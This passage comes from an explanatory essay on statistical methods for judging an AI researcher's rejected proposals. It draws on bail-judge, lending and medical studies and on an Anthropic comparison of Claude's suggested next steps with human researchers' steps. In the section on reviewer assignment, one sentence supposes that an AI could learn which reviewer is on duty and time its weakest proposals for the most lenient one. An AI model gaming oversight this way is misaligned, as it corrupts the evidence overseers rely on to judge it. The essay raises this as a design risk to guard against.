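This marginal success rate is lower than the strict reviewer's 55%, which suggests that reviewers choose better than chance, at least near their thresholds. A marginal rate above 55% would have suggested that the strict reviewer was rejecting better ideas than he approved. If the strict reviewer adopted the lenient one's threshold, the company would run 20 more projects for every 100 proposals he reviewed and could expect about 6 more successes.

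The 30% estimate is very imprecise. With 100 proposals per reviewer, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 26 percentage points. To reduce that to 5 points, each reviewer would have to judge about 2,700 proposals, and the company would have to run about 2,700 projects in all. A busy court can supply that many cases more easily than a laboratory can finish that many projects. The rest of the arithmetic here treats the figures as exact.

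### The contraction algorithm

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a procedure called contraction, which tests whether a prediction rule would choose better than human decision-makers, and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. A company could use it to test whether the AI researcher's stated confidence picks better projects than the strict reviewer does. The steps are:

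1. Find the reviewer with the highest approval rate and take the proposals that this reviewer approved. The company has a result for every one of them.
2. Rank these proposals by the rule under test, here the AI's confidence.
3. Drop the lowest-ranked proposals until the number left, as a share of everything the lenient reviewer saw, matches the strict reviewer's approval rate.
4. Compare the results of the remaining proposals with the results of those the strict reviewer approved.

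If the lenient reviewer saw N proposals and approved n, and the strict reviewer's approval rate is r, the number to drop is

(1 − r) × N − (N − n).

In the example this is 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20. Suppose the 20 approved proposals in which the AI had least confidence included 4 successes. Dropping them leaves 40 proposals with 24 successes, compared with the strict reviewer's 22 out of 40. Selecting by the AI's confidence would then have done slightly better than the strict reviewer at the same approval rate. If the dropped proposals had included 10 successes, only 18 successes would remain, and the strict reviewer would have done better.

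The approval rates have to match because a stricter reviewer usually gets a higher success rate.

Contraction scores a two-stage screen in which the lenient reviewer makes the first cut and the AI makes the second, so it does not test the AI's confidence alone. He had already removed 40 proposals, and the AI may have been confident about some of them. His cuts make the AI's confidence look better than it is if he removed mostly bad ideas, and worse if he removed good ones.

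The procedure also cannot test an approval rate above the lenient reviewer's, which is 60% here. It scores the rule using only that reviewer's cases, so the result is unreliable if he has seen few proposals. Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis (2020), in *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labelled Data*, tried to overcome such limits with a causal model of how people decide and how cases turn out. The model replaces some of the missing data with assumptions about both.

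The best-known use of contraction is a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, they and Lakkaraju's group used differences in leniency between judges to show that an algorithm could do better than some judges at preventing new offences. Later researchers applied the idea to immigration detention. The same paper calls contraction a heuristic because its inventors did not work out exactly when the data are enough to determine the answer.

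### Extending the results to full approval

To find the unfiltered success rate, the company has to extrapolate beyond its most lenient reviewer to one who approves everything. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull faced the same difficulty when they studied whether New York City bail judges treated white and Black defendants of equal risk alike. They needed the average risk of everyone in each group, including the people judges had detained.

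They started with an imaginary judge who releases nearly every defendant. If the court assigned cases to this judge at random, the misconduct rate among the people he released would be close to the average for all defendants. No such judge exists, so they estimated his rate by extrapolating from real judges, who release different shares of their defendants.

A company can do this with its two reviewers, but it has to choose how to extend the pattern. One way is to extend a straight line through the two success counts. Going from 40 approvals to 60 added 6 successes, so going from 60 to 100 should add 12. That makes 40 successes per 100 proposals, or 40%.

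Another way is to extend a straight line through the success rates. The rate fell 8.3 points, from 55% to 46.7%, as approvals rose from 40 to 60. At that pace, another 40 approvals would lower it by 16.7 points, to 30%.

| Method | Unfiltered success rate | Success rate of the 40 proposals the lenient reviewer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through number of successes | 40% | 30% |
| Straight line through success rate | 30% | 5% |
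| Truth | 35% | 17.5% |

Both lines fit the reviewers' results perfectly, since a straight line can always pass through two points. They give different answers because they rest on different assumptions about the proposals nobody ran. The line through the number of successes implies that the rejected proposals are as good as the marginal ones, however far down the list they are. This is too optimistic if reviewers have any skill.

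The line through the success rate is too pessimistic and cannot hold all the way to full approval. It implies that total successes reach about 31 when a reviewer approves 86 proposals, then drop to 30 when he approves all 100. Running one more project cannot turn an earlier success into a failure, at least if every project gets its full requested budget.

The company can avoid choosing a line if it accepts a range. The lenient reviewer's proposals are a random half of the total, and 28 of his 100 succeeded. If none of his 40 rejected proposals would have worked, the unfiltered rate is 28%, and if all of them would have worked, it is 68%. The lottery has narrowed the no-assumptions range from 25%–75% to 28%–68%. If the company also assumes that the rejected proposals are no better than the marginal ones, at most 12 of the 40 would have succeeded, and the range becomes 28%–40%, which excludes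 the 50% record. This assumption seems reasonable for reviewers who have already shown some skill.

A more lenient reviewer would bring the two estimates closer together. Suppose the company had sent another 100 proposals to someone who approved 80 of them, and 32 succeeded. Extending straight lines from the two most lenient reviewers to full approval gives 36% using the number of successes and 33% using the success rate. These estimates differ by about 3 points instead of 10 because the lines extend over only the 20 proposals this reviewer rejected. So when a company reports a success rate estimated this way, the approval rate of its most lenient reviewer is a good guide to how much the estimate depends on results rather than the choice of curve.

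### Judges who override an algorithm

Bail is also the closest match to overseers overruling an AI. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide. The algorithm uses facts such as age and previous convictions to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. It then recommends release or detention, and judges often override it, both to release defendants and to detain them.

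A judge might override the algorithm simply because she prefers to release more or fewer people than it recommends. To remove the effect of this preference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those people with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did would get the same misconduct rate, however many she released, so any difference comes from ranking them differently.

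Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes of detained defendants in much the same way as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull. For a given risk score, they took all defendants at or below it, looked at how misconduct varied with judges' release rates, and extrapolated to a judge who releases everyone in that group. They repeated this for many risk scores to cover the range of the judges' release rates. They then counted how many judges did better or worse than the algorithm, allowing for chance.

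On average, judges who used their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

These results depend on the extrapolation, but apparently not on its exact form. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with straight lines and with a more flexible method that gives more weight to judges near the point of interest. The results were also similar when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants. Without using the random assignment, they could have concluded only that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was between 0% and 98%.

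The high-skill and low-skill judges used recorded information in a similar way and overrode the algorithm about equally often, so the difference between them seems to come from how they used unrecorded information. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built another algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The high-skill judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, and the low-skill judges did worse. In a survey, the high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, and the low-skill judges on demographic factors such as race. Low-skill judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

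A company could build the same kind of imitation for each of its reviewers. If the proposals a reviewer approves succeed more often than those his imitation would approve at the same rate, his hunches probably contain useful information. One memorable failure, like the one behind the rejection of the reordered training text, could affect a research reviewer much as a violent arrest affects a judge.

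The result for bail judges does not show that 90% of research overseers should stop overruling their AI. The bail algorithm's developers built and tested it on local defendants, and its scores predict misconduct well among the people judges released. An AI researcher's confidence may predict success much less well. Judges in this city also have one legal aim, to prevent misconduct while releasing most people, whereas an overseer may reject a promising project because it costs too much or duplicates another team's work. Angelova and colleagues note that their comparison is harder to interpret where decision-makers may pursue several aims, as in sentencing or college admissions.

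Evidence from other fields is mixed. According to one summary, hiring managers who often override a test's recommendations end up with worse hires. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline does not fit.

### What the override comparison says about dissent

A company can learn part of what it wants to know about dissent accuracy by comparing the reviewer and the AI at the same approval rate. For every proposal the reviewer rejects that the AI would have run, he approves one that the AI would have left out. The difference between their success counts comes entirely from these swaps.

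Suppose a reviewer replaces 10 of the AI's choices. Of those 10 choices, 5 would have succeeded, and 3 of the replacements did. The company has 2 fewer successes as a result, and a good estimate from lenient and strict reviewers would show this. Dissent accuracy could still be anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on how many of the 3 successful replacements replaced proposals that would also have succeeded.

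### Reviewer assignment as an instrument

Statisticians call the reviewer's identity an instrumental variable, or instrument. An instrument affects which proposals are approved but is unrelated to their quality. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses this idea to make comparisons between decision-makers more rigorous, and lists three conditions. First, reviewers must differ in what they approve, even among proposals with the same recorded features. Second, which reviewer gets a proposal must be unrelated to its unrecorded qualities or its chance of success. Third, the reviewer must affect the recorded result only through the decision to approve or reject.

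Let Z be 0 if a proposal goes to the strict reviewer and 1 if it goes to the lenient one. With A for approval and Y for success as before, the paper's formula for the success rate of all proposals is

P(Y = 1) = Cov(AY, Z) / Cov(A, Z).

With two reviewers, this is the difference in successes divided by the difference in approvals, or (0.28 − 0.22) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 30%. In practice the company would make the calculation separately for each kind of proposal. The result is the marginal success rate again, now offered as an estimate for every proposal. (It matches the straight line through the success rate only because the strict reviewer's approval rate happens to equal the lenient reviewer's rejection rate.)

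The marginal rate equals the overall rate only if, in addition to the three conditions, switching from a strict to a lenient reviewer raises the approval rates of good and bad proposals by the same amount. In the example, 35 of every 100 proposals would succeed. The strict reviewer approves 22 of these 35 and the lenient one 28, an increase of 17 percentage points in the approval rate. Of the 65 that would fail, the strict reviewer approves 18 and the lenient one 32, an increase of 22 points. Because the approval rate rises more for bad proposals, the formula gives 30% when the true rate is 35%.

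The formula can also err in the other direction and make the AI researcher look too good. This would happen if one reviewer approved only the best 5% of proposals and another the best 10%, because the marginal proposals would still be much better than average. The paper proves that its formula is right only when this extra condition holds, and describes the condition as overly strong. For cases where it fails, the paper derives the tightest possible bounds.

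More advanced statistics still require an assumption of this kind. Liu and colleagues developed tests and confidence sets for algorithms evaluated on selectively labelled data, so that an analyst can account for chance as well as missing outcomes. But to get an exact answer instead of a range, they assume that among cases with the same recorded features, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest. Assigning proposals to reviewers at random is most useful when that assumption is false, because it can provide information about proposals that reviewers rejected for unrecorded reasons.

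### Whether research reviewers meet the conditions

Companies rarely assign proposals to reviewers at random. They are more likely to send an idea about training data to someone who works on it, and that person's approval rate may be high because the AI researcher has good ideas on the subject. If easy topics go to lenient reviewers, the estimated marginal success rate will be too high. A company can largely fix this by assigning each proposal at random among the people qualified to review its topic. It would also have to stop the AI from choosing when to submit, because the AI might learn who is on duty and save its weakest ideas for the most lenient reviewer.

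Each reviewer also has to keep roughly the same standards throughout the comparison. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Research reviewers may become stricter when chips are scarce or a product launch is near. If the strict reviewer worked mainly in those months, the company would be comparing two periods as well as two people. A lottery that runs throughout the year avoids this.

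A harder condition to meet is that reviewers differ in how many proposals they approve but agree on which are better. Safety researchers who rate the same proposals often disagree, which suggests that approval varies by reviewer, but the cause may be taste rather than strictness. Differences in taste can make the marginal success rate meaningless.

Suppose both reviewers would approve the same 30 proposals out of 100, with 18 successes. The strict reviewer alone would approve another 10, with 4 successes, and the lenient reviewer alone would approve another 30, with 10 successes. Their totals are 22 successes out of 40 and 28 out of 60. Subtracting them gives 6 out of 20, but that 30% is not the success rate of an actual set of 20 marginal proposals. The lenient reviewer has 30 extra approvals, and a third of them succeed.

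The company can check for this by asking both reviewers to judge the same sample of proposals independently, which takes far less work than running them. If the strict reviewer approves many that the lenient one rejects, the company can't safely subtract one reviewer's results from the other's. Another warning sign is an impossible result, such as a lenient reviewer who approves 20 more proposals but gets fewer successes, though chance can also produce this in a short log.

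Angelova and colleagues' method does not require judges to rank defendants the same way. They consider this an important advantage, since judges who differ in skill will rank defendants differently. The method still requires the general pattern across judges to continue smoothly up to full release. A company would need many reviewers to see such a pattern, because with only two, it needs the double reviews to tell a difference in taste from a difference in threshold.

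One benefit of differences in taste is that the company can get results for more kinds of idea. In the example just given, 70 of every 100 proposals would be approved by at least one reviewer, compared with 60 if the lenient reviewer approved everything the strict one did.

### When the reviewer also affects the result

Bail researchers usually assume that a judge affects a defendant's recorded outcome only by releasing or detaining him, but this may not be quite true even for bail. Angelova and colleagues found that the high-skill judges were much more likely to release people on conditions such as drug treatment or counselling. These judges could appear better at predicting misconduct partly because their conditions prevent it.

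The problem is likely to be worse in research, because approval usually comes with staff, chips and advice. If both reviewers have the same budget, the lenient one spreads it over 60 projects and the strict one over 40. Suppose 3 of the lenient reviewer's projects fail because they get less support. With ordinary support, he would have had 31 successes, and the marginal rate would have been 9 out of 20, or 45%. The company instead sees 30% and underestimates the AI researcher's marginal ideas.

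Lenient grading has the opposite effect. A reviewer who approves proposals generously may also score their results generously. If he counts 4 failures as successes, his total rises from 28 to 32. The marginal rate rises from 30% to 50%, which makes the AI's marginal proposals look as good as its record.

The company can reduce both errors by setting each project's budget before the lottery and by having the project supported and its result scored by people who do not know which reviewer approved it. This would be a considerable change for a laboratory where the person who approves a project usually supervises it.

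### Proposals that every reviewer rejects

When reviewers are good, comparing their results usually lowers the AI researcher's apparent success rate. In the example, the recorded success rate is 50%, the marginal rate is 30%, and both straight lines put the unfiltered rate at 40% or less. If reviewers rejected better ideas than they approved, the comparison would raise the apparent rate. Either way, the new evidence comes from proposals near some reviewer's threshold, because changing the reviewer changes the decision only on those.

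The log contains no results for proposals that everyone would reject. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that whatever a program seems to learn about such cases is extrapolated from other cases. The paper proposes treating them as failures if there is good reason to think that the experts agree because they know something. In the example, all 40 proposals that the lenient reviewer rejected would count as failures, including the 7 that would have succeeded. This gives an unfiltered rate of 28%, the bottom of the range.

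Reviewers can also agree because they share a mistake. People who trained in the same laboratories will remember many of the same failures and have similar hunches about what works in larger models. If they all believe that the order of the training text doesn't matter in larger models, they will reject every proposal on the subject, and adding reviewers with the same background won't get any of those proposals tested. A company that wants to learn about such ideas through its ordinary approval process needs at least one reviewer who doubts the common view.

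## Estimating rejected proposals from the results of approved ones

A company that has only one overseer, or that never assigned proposals to reviewers at random, can still try to predict how its rejected proposals would have done, using the written record of every proposal and the results of the approved ones. Lenders do the same with reject inference, fitting a model to the loans they made and using it to predict whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

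### Imputation and weighting

Suppose the log records one feature of each of the 200 proposals: whether the idea is of a familiar or an unfamiliar kind.

| Kind of idea | Proposals | Approved | Succeeded | Success rate | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 80 | 44 | 55% | 20 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 80 |

Outcome imputation gives each rejected proposal the success rate of approved proposals of the same kind. The 20 rejected familiar ideas then count as 20 × 0.55 = 11 successes, and the 80 unfamiliar ones as 80 × 0.30 = 24. Adding these 35 to the 50 observed successes gives 85 out of 200, or 42.5%.

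Inverse probability weighting counts each approved proposal's result 1/e(x) times, so that it also represents similar proposals that were rejected. Here e(x) is the probability that a proposal with recorded features x is run. It is 0.8 for familiar ideas and 0.2 for unfamiliar ones, so each familiar result counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 results and each unfamiliar one as 1/0.2 = 5. The 44 familiar successes then count as 44 × 1.25 = 55 and the 6 unfamiliar ones as 6 × 5 = 30, which again add up to 85.

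Lenders get the same weights by counting accepted and rejected applicants. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) describes sorting applicants into bands by their predicted chance of acceptance. In a band with 20 accepted and 80 rejected applicants, each accepted applicant has a weight of 100/20 = 5, because they represent five people in the band.

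The two methods agree for a reason. Writing E for the average over all proposals, with A for approval and Y for success as before,

E[A × Y / e(X)] = E[P(A = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) / e(X)] = E[P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1)].

The approval probability cancels because e(X) is P(A = 1 | X). This leaves the success rate of approved proposals of each kind, averaged over all proposals, which is also what imputation calculates. It equals the unfiltered success rate if approved and rejected proposals with the same recorded features would succeed equally often. Statisticians then call the outcomes "missing at random", even though the overseers may have strongly favored some kinds of proposals over others.

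### The doubly robust estimator

With one feature, a company can simply count. With dozens, it has to model either success or approval, and either model may be wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both:

mean[ m(x) + (A / e(x)) × (Y − m(x)) ].

Here m(x) is the success rate a model predicts for a proposal with features x, and the mean covers all 200 proposals. A rejected proposal has A = 0, so the second term is zero and it contributes only its prediction. An approved proposal also contributes its prediction error, Y − m(x), weighted up to represent the errors the model probably makes on similar proposals that nobody ran.

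Suppose the success model predicts 50% for every proposal, whatever the kind of idea. Its predictions add up to 100 successes. The approved familiar ideas had 44 successes instead of the predicted 40, which adds 4 × 1.25 = 5. The approved unfamiliar ideas had 6 instead of the predicted 10, which subtracts 4 × 5 = 20. The total is 85 out of 200, so the estimate is 42.5% even though the success model is wrong. The estimate is also 42.5% if the success model is right and the approval model wrongly gives every proposal a 50% chance of approval, because the prediction errors within each kind then add up to zero. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 50%, the same as the uncorrected record.

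Both weighting and the doubly robust estimator need overlap, meaning that every kind of proposal has some chance of being run. One more success among the 20 approved unfamiliar ideas would raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for one more success among the familiar ones. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* gives a variance on the order of 1 / (η × (1 − η)), where η is the lowest approval probability. By that formula, the variance is about 16 times larger with an η of 1% than with an η of 20%.

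If overseers never approve a certain kind of idea, its weight is undefined. Imputation still produces a number, but only by extrapolating from other kinds. Weighting also depends on overseers being somewhat unpredictable. In *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, Banasik and Crook (2007) point out the paradox that if an analyst knew the approval rule perfectly, every approved case would have an approval probability of 1 and every rejected case a probability of 0, so there would be nothing to weight.

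### Which way the estimate errs

The true unfiltered rate in the example is 35%, so the 42.5% estimate closes only half of the 15-point gap. The estimate corrects for the overseers' preference for familiar ideas, which succeed more often, but not for their choice of the better ideas within each kind. Here, 7 of the 20 rejected familiar ideas and 13 of the 80 rejected unfamiliar ones would have succeeded. Those rates, 35% and 16%, are lower than the 55% and 30% among approved ideas. The overseers must have had unrecorded information, which neither the success model nor the approval model can use.

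Skilled overseers therefore make the AI researcher look too good even after the correction. If the overseers' unrecorded reasons are prejudices, the researcher looks worse than it is. Suppose 60 of the 100 rejected proposals would have succeeded, making the true success rate 55%. The log is unchanged, so the correction still lowers the estimate from 50% to 42.5%, further from the true rate.

Prejudice against a kind of idea is easier to correct when the records show which proposals are of that kind. Suppose 36 of the 80 approved familiar ideas succeeded, and 14 of the 20 approved unfamiliar ones. Applying those rates to the 20 familiar and 80 unfamiliar ideas that were rejected would add 20 × 0.45 + 80 × 0.70 = 65 successes. The overall success rate would then be 57.5%, compared with 50% for approved ideas alone. This estimate may be too high, because overseers who distrust unfamiliar ideas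 may approve only outstanding ones, and the 80 they rejected would then succeed less than 70% of the time.

### Sensitivity analysis

A company cannot tell from the log how far rejected proposals would fall short of their predictions, but it can calculate how much the shortfall would change the estimated success rate. Let k be the number of rejected proposals that would have succeeded, divided by the 35 that imputation predicts. The unfiltered success rate is then (50 + 35k) / 200.

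| k | Successes among rejected proposals | Unfiltered success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 33.75% |
| 0.57 (the truth here) | 20 | 35% |
| 1 | 35 | 42.5% |
| 1.43 | 50 | 50% |

If rejected proposals succeed half as often as predicted, the AI researcher's true success rate is 33.75%. For the true rate to match the 50% on record, rejected proposals would have to succeed 43% more often than approved proposals of the same kinds. Anyone who quotes the recorded rate as the true one therefore assumes, perhaps unknowingly, that the overseers had poor judgement within each kind.

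Other evidence can narrow the range for k. For example, the upper limit of 40% from the comparison of lenient and strict reviewers means that k is at most 0.86.

Lenders use an informal version of this called parcelling, described in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024). They divide rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and assume a higher default rate in each band than they observed among accepted applicants in the same band. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well they choose the increase.

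### Tests against loans that lenders would normally refuse

Statisticians doubted reject inference early on. In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), Hand and Henley divided the methods into three classes: extrapolating from accepted applicants, using the distribution of rejected applicants' features, and bringing in supplementary information. They concluded that the second cannot help without additional assumptions. Similarly, a company may have full descriptions of all 100 rejected proposals, but without results, those descriptions do not show how often such proposals succeed.

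Crook and Banasik explain their criticism of weighting as a version of the problem of unrecorded information. This problem can affect even a fully automated lender if the old scoring rule used a fact that predicts default and the new model leaves it out.

Testing the methods requires results for cases that a lender would normally refuse. Crook and Banasik had data from a lender that occasionally accepted almost everyone to learn from the results. The lender also recorded which applicants it would normally have accepted, about two-thirds of them. Crook and Banasik fitted one model to those applicants alone, a second to the same applicants with inverse probability weights, and a third to all applicants. They scored each model on 4,069 other applicants by how likely it was to rank a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one.

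The model fitted to normally accepted applicants scored 0.7818 and the one fitted to everybody scored 0.7837, so reject inference had almost no room to improve the results. Weighting lowered the score to 0.7765. Banasik and Crook suggest that the lender's ordinary standard was lenient enough that the first model's data already included plenty of bad borrowers, since nearly 30% of normally accepted applicants were bad. Weighting also gives a few marginal cases a large influence on the model, which adds error even when there is no bias to remove.

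Missing outcomes harmed the assessment of the model more than the model itself. The model classified 76.2% of borrowers correctly when Crook and Banasik tested it on normally accepted applicants, but only 70.8% when they tested it on all applicants. Similarly, a company's log might be good enough for ranking new proposals but lead the company to overestimate how well the ranking works.

Kozodoi and colleagues studied a harder case, using data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The data covered 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications, with 2,409 features each. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random. Of the accepted borrowers, 39% were at least three months behind on payments, compared with 66% of the random sample. In the terms used for AI proposals, the approved-only record was 61% and the unfiltered success rate was 34%.

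The accepted and rejected files cannot both be complete records of the same population. Accepted applicants who repaid make up 42% of the two files combined, but Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants, so the files probably leave out many rejected ones. A company that keeps poor records of rejected proposals would have the same difficulty, because every method here requires knowing how many proposals were rejected and of what kinds.

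Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to check several ways of predicting how a new scoring model would perform on all applicants. For example, they predicted the share of bad loans among the people the new model would accept.

| Method | Typical error in the predicted share of bad loans |
|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 3.6 points |
| Inverse probability weighting | 3.2 points |
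| Doubly robust | 11.7 points |
| Repeated random imputation | 1.3 points |

The doubly robust estimator did worst despite its theoretical advantage. Its guarantee holds only if at least one of its two models is right, and with 2,409 features both may have been wrong. The researchers also had to adapt the estimator, because it normally uses a result for whichever action the decision-maker took, and a refused loan has no result.

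The best method was the paper's own, called Bayesian evaluation. It uses an existing score to get each rejected applicant's chance of default, randomly assigns a default or a repayment according to that chance, and then measures the new model's performance. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The method succeeded because the existing scores were informative about rejected people. Monedo's approvals were also fully automated, which left little room for unrecorded information to affect them. In simulations where a hidden feature influenced approval, the method was less accurate but still outperformed the alternatives. Research overseers rely on hunches much more than an automated lender does, so a company that scores an AI researcher this way should expect larger errors than Monedo's.

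### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way in the 1970s to estimate the effect of unrecorded information from the data. His model has two equations. In the version that Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) use in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, they are, with simpler symbols:

approve if a(X) + u > 0; result = b(X) + z.

The term a(X) is the part of approval that the recorded features explain, and b(X) is the part of the result that they explain. The term u stands for the overseers' unrecorded reasons, and z for unrecorded causes of success. Heckman assumed that u and z follow a joint normal distribution and estimated the correlation between them. A positive correlation means that the overseers' unrecorded reasons tend to favor proposals that succeed, so it lowers the model's estimate for rejected proposals, while a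 negative correlation raises it.

The data can contain a clue about this correlation. If overseers approve an idea of a kind they usually reject, they probably had strong private reasons. If such ideas do better than their recorded features would suggest, those reasons seem to have been good. But the analyst may instead have misjudged how success depends on the features. To tell which, the analyst needs a variable that affects approval but not success, such as how many chips happened to be free that week. Balachandar and colleagues note that without such a variable, the estimate is weak and depends on the assumed form of the equations.

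Banasik and Crook find that Heckman's model improves on a single equation only when the decision-makers used extra information that affects the outcome and is missing from the outcome model. Overseers with good hunches would fit this description. Even so, the model's record in lending is unimpressive. In Monedo's data, the best version reduced the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 23.8%, and a version designed for yes-or-no outcomes raised it to 30.2%. In simulations, however, Kozodoi and colleagues found that Heckman's approach beat their own training method once people overrode more than 20% of automatic decisions. Ogundimu (2024), in *On Lasso and adaptive Lasso for non-random sample in credit scoring*, reports that researchers still disagree about the usefulness of Heckman's approach.

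### Treating unanimous rejection as a failure

De-Arteaga and two colleagues propose counting unanimously rejected cases as failures in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Their method first fits a model that predicts the human decision from the recorded features. It counts a case as a failure if the predicted chance of approval is below a small threshold, 5% in their experiments, and then applies inverse probability weighting to the rest.

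In the example, suppose 40 of the 80 rejected unfamiliar ideas concern the order of the training text, and no overseer would approve any of them. The method counts all 40 as failures. It applies the 30% rate to the other 40 rejected unfamiliar ideas, which gives 12 successes, and still counts 11 successes among the 20 rejected familiar ones. The estimate falls from 42.5% to 36.5% (73 out of 200). It would be the same even if all 40 ideas about text order would have worked, in which case the true rate would be at least 45%.

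De-Arteaga and her colleagues tried the method on calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. On the real data it made no overall difference, because staff confidently dismissed few calls. When the researchers replaced some of the labels with simulated ones, it did much better than a model trained only on observed outcomes. But they had set up that test so that the calls staff were likely to dismiss were true negatives, which made the staff right by definition.

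Most organisations have only one expert decision per case, so it is hard to tell whether experts agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, measure how much each expert's past decisions influence a model that predicts expert decisions. If a confident prediction depends on the decisions of many experts rather than one or two, they infer that the experts agree. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share mistakes or biases, and that observed data alone cannot generally rule this out.

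Entering the 40 ideas as failures assumes that the overseers were right to reject them, so a company can't use this method to find out whether they were wrong. The AI researcher's dissent accuracy on those ideas is zero before anybody has checked them. The method is reasonable when there are separate grounds for trusting a rejection, for instance if the proposal needs more chips than the company owns. Applying it to all rejections is much riskier. Kozodoi and colleagues found that labelling every rejected applicant as bad produced the worst of the ten scoring models they compared.

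### Pseudo-labels, domain constraints and expert guesses

Newer methods fill in missing outcomes with better guesses or stronger assumptions. A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used as if it were an observed result. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* starts with a model fitted to patients whom doctors tested for a disease. The researchers use the model to estimate each untested patient's probability of illness, refit it using those probabilities, and repeat both steps until the probabilities settle. The refitting also lowers the estimates for untested patients, especially when doctors usually test similar people. The method worked well in simulations and on partly simulated hospital data. However, it assumes that the recorded features determine a patient's risk, so it does not solve the problem of overseers' private reasons.

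Kozodoi and colleagues also use pseudo-labels, but first discard the rejected applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because a model's guesses about them are least reliable. They found that this filtering produced most of the improvement. Filtering helps a lender train a better model, but a company that wants to estimate the success rate of all its AI researcher's proposals cannot leave out the ones least like those it approved.

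Balachandar and colleagues add facts from outside the data, which they call domain constraints. They studied breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, about half of whom had a mammogram within ten years. Of those tested, 3% were diagnosed with cancer. Without constraints, the model estimated that risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts medical evidence, because younger women who get tested are unusually likely to have cancer. When the researchers fixed the overall rate at 2%, from national statistics, the age pattern became plausible.

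A company has no national statistics on AI research proposals, and the overall success rate is the number it wants to know. It could estimate this rate by running proposals chosen by lottery. The study's other constraint is that certain features affect testing only through the patient's risk. The equivalent for research would be to assume that a proposal's topic, for example, affects overseers' decisions only through the proposal's chance of success. Overseers prejudiced against the topic would violate that assumption.

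Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, a study of 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal event had occurred, so nobody knows whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment.

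A neural network trained only on patients with known outcomes, 68% of whom had recovered, gave the other patients far better chances of recovery than the experts did, with an average difference of 41 percentage points. Training it strongly on the experts' estimates cut the difference to 5 points and barely changed its ability to rank the known patients. But its probabilities for those patients became much less accurate, with the average squared error rising from 0.116 to 0.407.

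If the experts are right, a record based on known outcomes greatly overstates the other patients' chances. But Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as true outcomes. Experts who share the treating doctors' pessimism would give the same low estimates even if that pessimism were unjustified.

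## Asking forecasters and judges whether a rejected proposal would have worked

The experts in the cardiac arrest study estimated how patients would have fared if doctors had continued treatment. A company can ask people or AI models for similar estimates about its rejected proposals. A forecaster predicts a proposal's result from the written plan. A judge compares the proposal with what the overseers ran instead, and often knows how that turned out. AI models are cheap enough to do either job for every rejected proposal, and researchers have tested them in both.

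### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that closely resembles judging overruled proposals. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that led the session astray before it got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the human or the AI had suggested the better step.

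Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 other moments when the human's next step was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

Nobody carried out the AI's suggestions. The judge could see what followed from the human's step, but had to predict what would have followed from the AI's. The 64% is therefore the share of suggestions that a Claude model rated as better than the human's step.

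Anthropic acknowledges that the test does not compare human and AI judgement like for like, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human could have done better. That choice favours any alternative to the human's original step, so another human researcher shown the same work might also beat it more than half the time. Anthropic does not report such a comparison. The rise from 51% to 64% between the two models is more informative, because both were tested on the same moments.

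### How the mix of moments sets the overall figure

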